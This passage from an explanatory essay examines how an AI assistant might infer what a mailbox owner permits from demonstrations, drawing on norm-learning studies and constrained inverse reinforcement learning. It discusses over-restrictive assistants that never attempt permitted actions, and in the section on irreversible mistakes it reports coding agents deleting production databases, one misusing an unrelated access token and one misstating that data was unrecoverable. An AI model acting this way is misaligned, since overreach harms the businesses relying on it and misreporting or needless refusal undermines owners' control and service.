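
Earlier results were less consistent. In the first experiment by Gaus and Nichols, with 114 people, participants who had learned prohibitions inferred natural liberty significantly more often than chance. Those who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. A second experiment with 49 people had the same outcome. A later experiment with 93 people found a clear difference between the groups, and *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) reports both inferences across several experiments. A default-deny learner needs to infer a general prohibition from permissions, and in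 this line of work that inference took longer to show up reliably.

People also seem to generally assume that actions are allowed unless prohibited. In the experiment with 93 people, those who learned one permission and one prohibition answered much more like the group that had learned only prohibitions than the group that had learned only permissions. If human readers treat a mailbox record in the same way, an owner who adds "never change the access settings" to the demonstrations may unintentionally suggest that everything else is allowed.

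Nichols and Gaus found that this leaning weakens when the unmentioned action could do harm. The teaching model alone does not predict this, because the teacher is equally silent about harmless and harmful actions. People apparently also rely on their existing beliefs about the action, or about how bad a mistake would be. A person in the assistant's place might therefore set a reminder but not press the delete button, although neither action appears in the record.

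Adults evidently infer less about other actions from a list of duties than from a list of permissions. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. These participants rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn at 4.02, which is not significantly different from the midpoint of the scale, though they leaned against calling the visit forbidden. The skills that agents draft from recorded workflows also consist of steps to carry out. Someone who takes those steps as instructions has less reason to treat everything else as forbidden than someone who takes them as a list of what is allowed.

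Stegall and colleagues also told the story to 103 children between four and six years old, with simpler wording.

| What the children heard about the red and yellow barns | Most common answer about the green barn |
|---|---|
| "It's okay" to go in | Not okay (23 of 34) |
| "It's not okay" to go in | Okay (25 of 35) |
| Mice "have to" go in | Not okay (23 of 33) |

The result after permissions just missed statistical significance, and the researchers had not finished collecting data. After prohibitions, older children inferred liberty more often than younger ones. The answers about duties are the most surprising, because the children became strict where the adults were undecided. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may confuse what one should do with what one can do, and that adults in individualist cultures may assume people are free once they have met their obligations.

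### From stated rules to shown actions

All of these participants received rules in words. An assistant that learns from demonstrations sees only actions, which are not labeled as permissions. Experiments in which children watch an adult use a toy better match this situation.

Bonawitz and colleagues built a toy out of colored pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, and other parts lit up, played notes or held a mirror. In their first experiment, with 85 preschoolers, an experimenter handled the toy in one of four ways and then left the child to play with it. A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, varied the audience. The table gives averages per child, and the last column counts the three functions the experimenter had not demonstrated.

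| What the experimenter did | Kinds of action the child tried | Other functions the child found |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Demonstrated the squeak as "how my toy works" | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Did the same, then broke off because she had forgotten something | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Made the toy squeak as if by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Demonstrated nothing | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
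| Taught the child directly | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| Taught another child nearby | 3.94 | 0.75 |
| Taught the child's parent nearby | 5.31 | 1.31 |
| Made the toy squeak because she liked it | 5.13 | 1.00 |

All the children saw the same squeak, except those to whom the experimenter demonstrated nothing. They explored less when they had reason to think that a knowledgeable person had chosen the demonstration for someone who knew as little as they did. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the teaching model, in which a teacher who knew of other functions would have demonstrated them. An interrupted demonstration does not support that inference, since the teacher might have been about to show more. A lesson for a parent is also weak evidence that there are no other functions, because the teacher may have left out what adults already know. The researchers could not rule out that the children paid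 less attention when the learner was their own parent.

The weight an absence deserves also depends on the recording. It deserves more if the owner recorded the session for the assistant than if someone collected the owner's ordinary activity afterwards. A recording that stops at a time limit, such as Anthropic's limit of about ten minutes, may resemble the interrupted lesson. A training video for experienced staff may leave out drafts because its intended audience already knows that drafts are fine.

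Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of this work with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and added a condition in which the child found a function alone. The adult then said "This is how this toy can be played with!", just as she did after demonstrating a function herself. Children who had watched a demonstration tried 4.44 kinds of action, and those who had found a function themselves tried 5.75. The demonstration group differed significantly from the other three experimental groups taken together. It also found fewer functions, but that difference did not pass the study's stricter threshold. In a further analysis, children tried fewer kinds of action after either form of teaching, so the adult's remark may narrow exploration slightly even without a demonstration.

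A child who finds a function that an adult then confirms is like an agent that makes a request a user then approves. The child chose the example, so the adult's silence about other functions means less. Zsoldos and Király describe a similar result from Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum's earlier research on word learning. When a teacher applied a new word to three identical objects, learners tended to reserve the word for exact matches. When children picked the three objects themselves, they treated the likeness as a coincidence and used the word more broadly.

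In these experiments, the children were drawing conclusions about what the toy could do, not what they were allowed to do with it. Nobody suggested that any part of it was off-limits, and in the first experiment the experimenter invited every child to figure out how the toy worked. A child who stopped exploring may have believed that there was nothing left to find, rather than that touching the other parts would be wrong.

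In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), three-year-olds saw an adult do something without any sign, in words or behavior, that a rule applied. The children inferred a rule anyway and objected when others broke it. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had also found that young children treat new actions as right or wrong ways of doing things even when nobody is teaching them or using the language of rules.

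This is the nearest human parallel to an agent that turns a demonstration into a prohibition, and it is discouraging because the children's rule had no basis in the adult's intentions. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology describes them as inferring norms "where adults see none". The rule also concerned the right way to do what the adult had done, so it is weak evidence about how people treat unrelated actions. The preschoolers with the squeaking toy took more account of why the adult had acted, and an assistant should do the same if it draws any conclusions from what a demonstrator didn't do.

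### Natural liberty and exploration

The experiments on rules show what people infer, but they do not settle which closure principle a community should adopt. Gaus and Nichols argue that people can learn either principle, but that natural liberty suits open, changing societies better because these societies constantly face circumstances that no existing rule covers and need to explore them effectively. Their argument draws on John Stuart Mill's defense of experiments in living. Under residual prohibition, someone has to judge and permit a new practice before anyone has tried it. Under natural liberty, people can try it, others can see how it turns out, and the community can prohibit whatever goes badly.

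The argument exposes a weakness in the subset principle, which relies on later examples to correct a guess that is too small. If the owner keeps recording new sessions, a draft will eventually appear in one of them. But an assistant that treats drafts as forbidden and learns only from approvals of its own requests will never request one, so the owner will never approve one. The assistant can then stay too restrictive indefinitely, and the problem may go unnoticed, because nobody complains about a draft that was never written. A default-allow assistant would have written a draft and learned whether it was allowed.

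A mailbox, though, lacks several features that make exploration worthwhile in a society. People who try a new way of living bear much of the risk themselves, while the assistant experiments with other people's correspondence. Exploration teaches something only if somebody sees the result, and a mailbox's owner may not discover for months that a message is gone. In a society, different people try different things and the rest can copy what works. A thousand offices that use the same assistant may all get the same experiment at once, and if it is a bad one, all of them will suffer from it before the first complaint arrives.

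The argument is therefore stronger for reminders than for deletions, which matches the finding that possible harm makes people less willing to infer liberty. An assistant can also sometimes explore by asking instead of acting without permission. If it asks once whether the owner would like reminders, it learns what a default-allow assistant would have learned by setting one, and the owner only has to answer a question.

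## Inferring prohibitions from a demonstrator who pursues a goal

The owner who recorded the twelve mailbox actions was probably just getting through the mail, and a learner can use that goal to infer prohibitions. If the owner didn't take an action that would have saved them work, it may be prohibited. They had no reason to take actions that wouldn't have helped, so their absence doesn't suggest a prohibition.

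### Shortcuts that nobody took

Suppose a customer writes in with a question. The owner could reply directly in one step, but in the recording the owner takes three steps by asking a colleague to phone the customer, reading the colleague's confirmation and labeling the message as answered. The assistant has to judge whether the owner forbids outside replies or just didn't send one this time.

A common model of choice gives each route a weight of e^(−cost). The probability of a route is its share of the total weight, so a person usually takes the lower-cost route. At a cost of 1 per step, the direct reply has a weight of 0.368 and the detour a weight of 0.050. An owner who allows both takes the detour with a probability of 0.050 / (0.368 + 0.050), or about 12%. An owner who forbids outside replies must take the detour every time. One recording of the detour therefore favors "forbidden" over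 "allowed" by about 8.4 to 1, and three favor it by about 590 to 1.

Now suppose a colleague asks a question and the owner replies in one step, although they could have written a draft, set a reminder to check it and sent it later. The owner would reply directly about 88% of the time if this longer route were allowed, and always if it were forbidden. A direct reply is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely if the longer route is forbidden. It would take 17 such recordings to give as much evidence of a prohibition as one recording in which the owner avoids a shortcut.

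In general, if the unused route would have been better for the demonstrator by Δ, each demonstration favors a prohibition by 1 + exp(Δ) to 1. If it would have been worse by Δ, the ratio is 1 + exp(−Δ) to 1. When the two routes are equally good, Δ is 0 and the ratio is 2 to 1, the same as the size principle gives for two equally likely actions. Deleting a message would not have answered either question, so the absence of deletions from these two recordings is not evidence of a prohibition.

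### Adding prohibitions one at a time

Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a person's goal from their behavior. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the goal as known and infer the prohibitions. Their method needs three things:

- a model of the environment that covers every situation, the actions available in it and where they lead;
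- a reward, meaning a score for how well a course of action serves the demonstrator, such as minus the distance walked;
- demonstrations that never break the prohibitions.

If the set of prohibitions C allows a course of action ξ, the probability of ξ is exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C), where R(ξ) is its reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every allowed course of action. A new prohibition doesn't change the rewards of the demonstrations, but it can make Z(C) smaller, which makes every demonstration more probable. The best prohibition is therefore the one that removes the most probability mass without ruling out any demonstration.

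Without further limits, this criterion always leads to forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated, because every extra prohibition makes Z smaller or leaves it unchanged. Pure maximum likelihood thus arrives at default-deny. Scobee and Sastry regard that answer as trivial and avoid it by adding simple prohibitions, each covering one state, one action or one feature of the environment, in a fixed procedure:

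1. Calculate how likely a demonstrator with no further prohibitions would be to use each state, action or feature at least once.
2. Set aside those that appear in a demonstration, and provisionally forbid the likeliest of the rest.
3. Measure how much closer the predicted behavior has come to the demonstrated behavior. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.
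4. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, keep the prohibition and repeat. Otherwise discard it and stop.

In the example of the customer's question, suppose the owner could also have spent six steps changing the access settings so that a colleague could handle the message. In every recording, the owner takes the three-step detour instead.

| Way to deal with the customer | Steps | Probability with no prohibitions | Probability after forbidding outside replies |
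|---|---|---|---|
| Reply directly | 1 | 87.6% | 0% |
| Ask a colleague to phone | 3 | 11.8% | 95.3% |
| Change the access settings | 6 | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Forbidding outside replies removes most of the probability from undemonstrated behavior, so the procedure adds that prohibition first. The KL divergence falls from 2.13 to 0.05. Forbidding changes to the access settings could lower it by only another 0.05, which is less than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, so the procedure stops. The assistant remains free to change the access settings, even though the owner would not accept such changes.

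Repeating the same recording would not change this result. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it depends on the pattern of the demonstrations and not on their number. Under the same model of choice, a hundred recordings of the detour would favor a ban on access changes by about 129 to 1, but the stopping rule does not take this accumulated evidence into account. The rule keeps out prohibitions that improve the fit only slightly, but it also keeps out some real ones.

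The method starts with no prohibitions and adds one only if that prohibition explains a noticeable part of the demonstrator's behavior, so it produces a small set. Everything else stays allowed, including actions the demonstrator had no use for. This makes the method effectively default-allow, with exceptions learned from the data.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. It found several of the true prohibitions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method matched the data closely but added many false prohibitions.

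They also learned a reward from people crossing an empty floor space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the same space. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and it wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden. An office could use the same design by comparing recordings from before and after it introduced a rule.

### From a list to a neural network

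Checking prohibitions one by one is impractical when situations vary continuously, as they do for a moving robot. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network that gives each action in each situation a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The method still requires a known reward, but it needs only a simulator to practice in, not a full description of the environment.

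In their example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can infer from the detour that it should avoid the shorter bridge, without knowing why.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what the network currently forbids. In the second, training lowers the network's values for the agent's behavior and raises them for the expert's. If the two behave alike, these changes cancel out. The procedure runs for a preset number of rounds, and within each round it stops adjusting the network early if the agent's simulated behavior is too outdated to be useful. An extra term in the training objective pushes all values toward 1, which favors the fewest prohibitions that explain the expert's behavior.

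That restraint proved useful when Anwar and colleagues moved the learned prohibitions to other simulated robots. The prohibitions came from demonstrations by a four-legged robot that was not allowed to go far in one direction. Two simpler methods had learned prohibitions from the same demonstrations, and one of them had matched the expert on the original task. Neither broke any rules on the new robots, but both earned less reward than an agent that ignored the prohibitions. They had forbidden too much, but this had not shown up while the robot and its task stayed the same.

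Inferring a small set of prohibitions is still a choice, because larger sets can also fit the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives an example in which an expert goes around the middle of a grid, and three different forbidden regions would each explain the path. The usual methods prefer the middle region because it explains the extra steps. The top and bottom rows may also be off-limits, but the path can't show this because the expert had no reason to enter them.

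The data also don't settle whether an avoided action is forbidden or only penalized. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an expert passes up a route worth 10 for one worth 9. Either a ban or a penalty slightly greater than 1 would explain this. If the second route later becomes worth a little less, a learner that inferred the penalty may take the first route, while one that inferred a ban will not. In the mailbox, the assistant might see the owner make a three-step detour and infer that the penalty for an outside reply is slightly greater than that for two extra steps. When the colleague is on holiday and the detour takes five steps, it would write to the customer.

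An inferred ban can also be wider than the rule behind it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods tend to learn the situations where breaking the rule has become unavoidable, as well as those where it is already broken. Suppose the owner never opens certain customer messages because the mail program would automatically send the customer a receipt. The assistant may learn not to open them, although the real rule is against contacting these customers and opening the messages would be harmless in a program without receipts.

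Recent work has focused on making the inference safer and more efficient. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use safe demonstrations to learn a model of how a system responds to actions. They then use the model to generate nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward, and treat those as examples of forbidden behavior, so no robot has to break a rule to supply them. The main version of the method assumes that the reward is known and that small changes could not improve the demonstrators' behavior.

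Liu and colleagues report that some methods treat behavior missing from the demonstrations as unlabeled and mark as forbidden only the part they can identify reliably.

### Allowing only mixtures of what people showed

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoCoRL, a method that allows only behavior that must be acceptable given that all the demonstrations were. It does not try to explain why demonstrators avoided something. It can use demonstrators with different and unknown goals, as long as the same limits apply to all of them.

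It describes each way of behaving by averages of measured quantities, called features. Suppose two people have looked after the mailbox. On a typical day, one archives 30 messages and sends 2 internal replies, and the other archives 6 and sends 14. Each person is a point on a chart of archived messages against replies. Alternating between their two ways of working gives an average of 18 archived messages and 8 replies, which is the midpoint between their points. With more people, the set of all possible mixtures is the area inside a rubber band stretched around their points, called the convex hull.

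Every mixture of the two people's behavior is safe because Lindner and colleagues define each limit as a cap on a weighted sum of the features, such as the total number of archived messages and replies. If both people stay under the cap, any average of the two does too. This holds even if the demonstrators are unskilled and nobody knows what they wanted. However, the limits apply to averages, so one day may exceed a cap if other days make up for it, and only a cap of zero amounts to a ban.

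A day with 30 archived messages and 14 replies lies outside the hull, although each number appears in a demonstration. The owner might cap the total at 32, a limit that both people respect but this day exceeds. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any behavior outside the hull, there is a set of limits that rules it out and under which every demonstrator behaved as well as possible. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee that a set larger than the hull is safe.

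If each kind of action is a feature, the convex hull implies default-deny. Nobody in the demonstrations deletes a message, so every mixture of them contains zero deletions, and any behavior that includes one falls outside the hull. Drafts and reminders fall outside for the same reason, which gives the two over-restrictions of default-deny for the mailbox owner described earlier. Given the customer detour, Scobee and Sastry's procedure forbids only outside replies. It correctly allows drafts and reminders, but it also allows forwarding outside, deletion and changes to the access settings, which are three possible overreaches.

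The guarantee depends on the features. If the designer measures only "messages removed from the inbox", archiving and deleting look the same, and an assistant that deletes 18 messages a day would appear to be inside the hull. The proof's premise then fails, because no cap on the number of removed messages can express a ban on deletion. The guarantee also requires the demonstrations to be safe. The averages usually have to be estimated from a limited number of recordings, and the guarantee is then only that, with high probability, the assistant will not exceed any limit by more than a small amount.

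Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with methods that learn a reward or a penalty from the demonstrations. On simulated grids, CoCoRL's solutions were consistently safe and approached the best safe solution as the number of demonstrations grew, while none of the reward-learning methods became safe. In a driving simulator, the demonstrations showed cars turning left and right at an intersection, and the test was to drive straight ahead. CoCoRL again stayed within the limits. The reward-learning methods mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the driving goal.

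This safety made CoCoRL less useful. It needed about 200 demonstrations before it drove well. When the search for a driving policy found none inside a small hull, the car stood still in front of the intersection, which was safe but brought no reward. To converge to the best safe behavior, CoCoRL also needs demonstrators whose goals vary enough to explore the edges of what the limits allow. If everyone who records the mailbox wants the same few things done, the hull stays small no matter how many recordings they make.

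### One written rule at a pedestrian crossing

Neither approach uses anything the owner has stated in words. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) tested how much a single written rule adds, using a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. In each situation the car can stay put or move forward one position. A hidden rule lets it enter the crosswalk only on green, with no pedestrian closer than three meters and no emergency vehicle around. It may always wait at the stop line but must never stop on the crosswalk.

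In each of five runs, 300 simulated drivers demonstrated driving that obeyed the hidden rule. The drivers never encountered about 81 of the 216 situations, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian closer than three meters. They also never hesitated at a green light. The tests used 2,000 new drivers per run, half of whom broke the rule.

Sulc compared four ways of judging the moves:

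- The lookup permitted exactly the moves that appeared in the demonstrations.
- The classifier was a neural network that learned from the demonstrations alone.
- The filter was the same classifier with one written rule applied afterwards, which banned being on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it.
- The combined model learned from the demonstrations and the written rule together, and from a requirement that every situation must have at least one permitted move.

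| | Lookup | Classifier | Filter | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, pedestrian on the crosswalk | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Violations caught, pedestrian 1–2 meters away | 100% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Lawful waits wrongly flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Law-abiding drivers wrongly flagged | 79% | 38% | 38% | 20% |
| Situations with no permitted move | 81 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

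The lookup applies default-deny literally, forbidding whatever was not in its data. It therefore caught every violation near a pedestrian, but it also flagged 79% of the drivers who had done nothing wrong. In 81 situations it permitted neither staying nor moving, which would leave a real car with no lawful option. Von Wright found the same difficulty in a rule that forbids everything without a permission.

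The classifier made the opposite mistake. It had learned that drivers enter on green and generalized this to green lights with a pedestrian on the crosswalk, which no demonstration covered. It therefore allowed every car that drove at a pedestrian in that situation. The written rule corrected this, but the filter still treated waiting as forbidden, so the car had no permitted move in three situations.

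Only the requirement that some move always be available solved that problem. Once the rule forbade entering, waiting was the only move left, and the combined model permitted it in most cases, although it had never seen a driver wait at green. The written rule also affected nearby situations it did not mention, but unreliably, since the 29% in the table has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the five runs.

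None of the models learned that a driver may wait at green when the nearest pedestrian is farther away. No demonstrator did this, and the rule didn't imply it. Sulc presents the experiment as an illustration, not a benchmark, and notes that a plain lookup does as well as any model in situations close to the demonstrations. For the mailbox, Sulc suggests giving the assistant at least one rule about situations the recordings don't cover, and checking that every rule leaves it some permitted action, such as leaving a message alone and telling the owner.

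### When the learner misjudges the demonstrator

An avoided shortcut is evidence of a prohibition only if we know what the demonstrator wanted. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, notes that different combinations of rewards and prohibitions can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume that the reward is known.

Suppose the owner has colleagues phone customers because customers like it, which makes the three-step route better for the owner than the direct reply by the equivalent of two steps. The owner would be happy for the assistant to reply directly. A correct calculation would treat ten recordings of the phone call as only weak evidence of a prohibition, at about 3.6 to 1. An assistant that considers only the number of steps would put the odds at more than a billion to 1, and further recordings would make it more confident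 in a prohibition that doesn't exist.

The opposite mistake, leaving a benefit out of the assumed reward, hides real prohibitions. If the company pays for storage, deleting old messages would have saved money every week, so the owner's failure to delete them would be strong evidence that deletion is prohibited. An assistant whose assumed reward counts only steps would assign no benefit to deletion and infer nothing from its absence. The convex hull avoids both mistakes because it does not use the reward.

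A demonstrator may also lack the means to take the shortcut. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that controls only some directions at a time. Their demonstrations are slow and jerky, although nobody has forbidden smooth movement. The researchers used the demonstrations only to learn what progress toward the goal looks like, and let the robot find its own way there. A real arm trained this way moved an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds under ordinary imitation.

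Their approach treats the missing movements as allowed, which is right when the joystick is the only obstacle. The researchers also mention that interfaces may restrict people to keep hardware safe, and a robot that learned to exceed a safety limit would be overreaching. In the mailbox example, an owner who records on a phone whose mail app has no reminder button will never demonstrate setting a reminder. The assistant should check which actions the demonstrator had available before it infers anything from the ones they left out.

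Demonstrations also often come from several people with different levels of skill, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes. Less consistent people choose the lower-cost route less reliably, so their detours are weaker evidence of a prohibition. If costs had half as much influence on the owner, the customer detour would favor a prohibition by about 3.7 to 1 instead of 8.4 to 1. With no influence, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1.

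Slips cause more trouble, because Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration respects it. One accidental reply to a customer among hundreds of detours would rule out a ban on outside replies. An unacceptable demonstration also breaks the convex hull's guarantee, because the hull expands to include it.

Habit is harder to detect because a habitual demonstrator makes no mistakes and has every action available. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner always asks a colleague to phone out of routine, regardless of what they would permit. Then the odds in favor of "forbidden" can never exceed 10 to 1, however many detours the assistant sees.

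Recordings of a different situation can make a prohibition easier to infer. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reveal as much as possible about an unknown limit. The mailbox assistant could likewise ask the owner to record what they do when the mailbox is full and new messages are bouncing. Deletion would then be the obvious shortcut. If the owner instead spends an hour moving attachments to a shared drive, the lack of deletions is much stronger evidence that deletion is prohibited than it was in a week of routine mail.

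## Weighing irreversible mistakes against lost usefulness

Demonstrations seldom establish whether the owner forbids an action, so the assistant must also weigh the consequences of a wrong guess. Two coding agents that deleted companies' databases show how hard those consequences are to judge in advance.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the coding company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

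The other case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. The agent took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving at their counters.

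When Crane wrote his post, the newest backup he could use was three months old. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane later confirmed the data was back. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through Railway's website, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to those deletions.

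Both deletions turned out to be reversible, but one agent overestimated the damage and the other underestimated it. Replit's agent described recoverable data as lost. The PocketOS agent said afterwards that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The Replit agent broke an explicit instruction, so no default would have changed the outcome. The PocketOS case is less clear. Crane says the agent violated its safety rules, but the rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't cover deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so an agent that followed default-deny would have had to refuse or ask for permission.

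### When to act, refuse or ask

Let p be the probability that the owner would forbid an action. Taking the action brings a benefit B if the owner would accept it and does harm H if not, and refusing is worth zero. Acting is then worth (1 − p)B − pH on average, which is positive when p is below B/(B + H).

Interrupting the owner to ask causes a loss of q. If the owner answers correctly, the assistant gains B whenever the action is permitted and never causes H, so asking is worth (1 − p)B − q. Asking is better than acting when pH is greater than q, and better than refusing when (1 − p)B is greater than q. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between q/H and 1 − q/B.

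The table gives the results for a benefit of 1 and a question that costs 0.1.

| | Harm of 1 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | p below 10% | p below 0.01% |
| Ask | p from 10% to 90% | p from 0.01% to 90% |
| Refuse without asking | p above 90% | p above 90% |
| If nobody can answer, act when | p is below 50% | p is below 0.1% |

Greater possible harm lowers the point at which the assistant should stop acting and start asking. It doesn't change the point at which the assistant should stop asking and refuse, which depends only on the benefit of the action and the burden of asking. Greater possible harm is therefore a reason to refuse only if nobody can give a reliable answer. Otherwise it is a reason to ask.

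Suppose the assistant estimates a 5% chance that the owner would object to archiving a newsletter from a new sender, and the same chance for deleting an apparent duplicate. Archiving is easy to reverse, so H is 1. Acting is worth 0.90 and asking is worth 0.85, so the assistant should archive the newsletter. For the deletion, H is 1,000 because the message may be the only copy. Acting is worth −49.05 and asking is still worth 0.85, so the assistant should ask.

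What the assistant should do about drafts depends on how it explains the record. Under the size principle, with all 64 permitted sets equally likely at first, the chance that the owner forbids any given undemonstrated kind of action is about 92%. That is just high enough for the assistant to refuse without asking. If the assistant thinks it equally likely that the week's mail required no other kinds of action, this chance falls back to about 51%, and it should ask.

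The rule assumes, first, that the owner answers correctly instead of approving out of habit. If the owner wrongly approves 2% of forbidden deletions, the value of asking about the duplicate drops by 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1, from 0.85 to −0.15, and refusing becomes the best choice.

It also assumes that every forbidden action does the full harm. If the mail system keeps deleted messages for 48 hours, and the owner notices 99% of mistakes in that time, the expected harm of a forbidden deletion falls from 1,000 to about 10. The assistant can then delete without asking when p is below 1% instead of 0.01%. Railway's interface change similarly makes deletion less dangerous without improving the agent's judgment.

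The estimate of p is the weakest part. An assistant cannot tell from a record of twelve actions whether the chance of an objection is 1% or 0.01%, yet with a harm of 1,000 the right choice depends on it. An agent can also understand what the owner wants but misjudge what the action will do, as with the volume that turned out to hold live data. Often it can find out more without bothering anyone. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that an agent that cannot confirm something it relies on make one limited check, then hand the matter to a person if that doesn't settle it. The mailbox assistant could search for the other copy before deleting a duplicate.

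Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also argue that the usual tests reward agents for acting when they should not. They cite research on graders for web-browsing agents that gave zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card number. This amounts to setting H to zero. Acting is then better than refusing unless the action is certainly forbidden, and asking is never worthwhile.

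Their alternative is a program that stops an agent's next action when information, confirmation or authority is missing. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorized scenarios. I take the worst of these figures and assume that the program prevents 87.5% of the harm and loses 25% of the benefit. If a forbidden action does as much harm as an authorized action does good, the program does better than an agent that always goes ahead when more than 22% of actions are forbidden. If the harm is 1,000 times as large, the threshold falls to about 0.03%.

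### What irreversibility adds

An irreversible action removes the chance to use information that arrives later, and a large H does not capture that loss. Suppose the assistant could delete an old project folder. The freed space is worth 1 this month. Next month, the auditors will announce whether they need the folder. Having deleted it is worth another 4 if they don't (a 60% chance) and −4 if they do (a 40% chance).

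Deleting now is worth 1 + 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, which is better than never deleting, so the rule above favors it. But the assistant can wait and delete the folder only if the auditors don't need it, which is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the assistant could restore a deleted folder, it should delete the folder at once and restore it on request, for a total of 3.4. The possible harm is the same in all three calculations, and only the ability to reverse the decision differs.

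The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land. They showed that uncertainty lowers the value of an irreversible development if better information will come later, even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value. In the folder example it is 1.6, the difference between the value of deciding next month with the auditors' answer (2.4) and without it (0.8). It would be zero if the auditors never replied.

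*SIGMA* (2026) contains a specification for AI models that goes further. Under it, a model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when an action may be irreversible. Waiting for the auditors doesn't require this risk aversion, because it increases the expected benefit. The specification's main reason for caution is that "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot".

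Mistakes in a long task are also harder to contain. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are still possible, and that later steps build on the agent's wrong assumptions. If the assistant deletes the current version of a price list, mistaking it for a duplicate, and then answers customers from the outdated one, the harm includes all those answers.

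### Fixed prohibitions and learned restraint

Waiting helps only if the assistant learns something in the meantime, and an assistant that neither tries an action nor asks about it may never learn whether it is allowed. The rule above understates the value of asking because it treats each decision as the last. If one answer about drafts settles the next 50 occasions, the assistant should ask when p is below 1 − q/(50B), which is 99.8%. An assistant that is 92% sure the owner forbids drafts should therefore still ask once.

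Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, compare a fixed prohibition with learned restraint. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same situation, and each copy either pursues its task or follows a rule of conduct. At any moment, the environment rewards the same choice for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

A learning agent starts with imaginary past observations in favor of the rule, and real observations gradually outweigh them. The more imaginary observations it has, the more strictly it follows the rule. With an infinite number, the rule becomes a prohibition that no experience can change.

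The table shows the results of 139 encounters with one situation. In the middle columns the rule is right, meaning humans never reward breaking it. In the last column the rule is mistaken, and humans reward breaking it 5% of the time.

| Imaginary observations for the rule | Rule right: expected violations per copy | Rule right: chance that 100 copies never violate it | Rule mistaken: chance that 100 copies survive |
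|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | Below 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| Fixed prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

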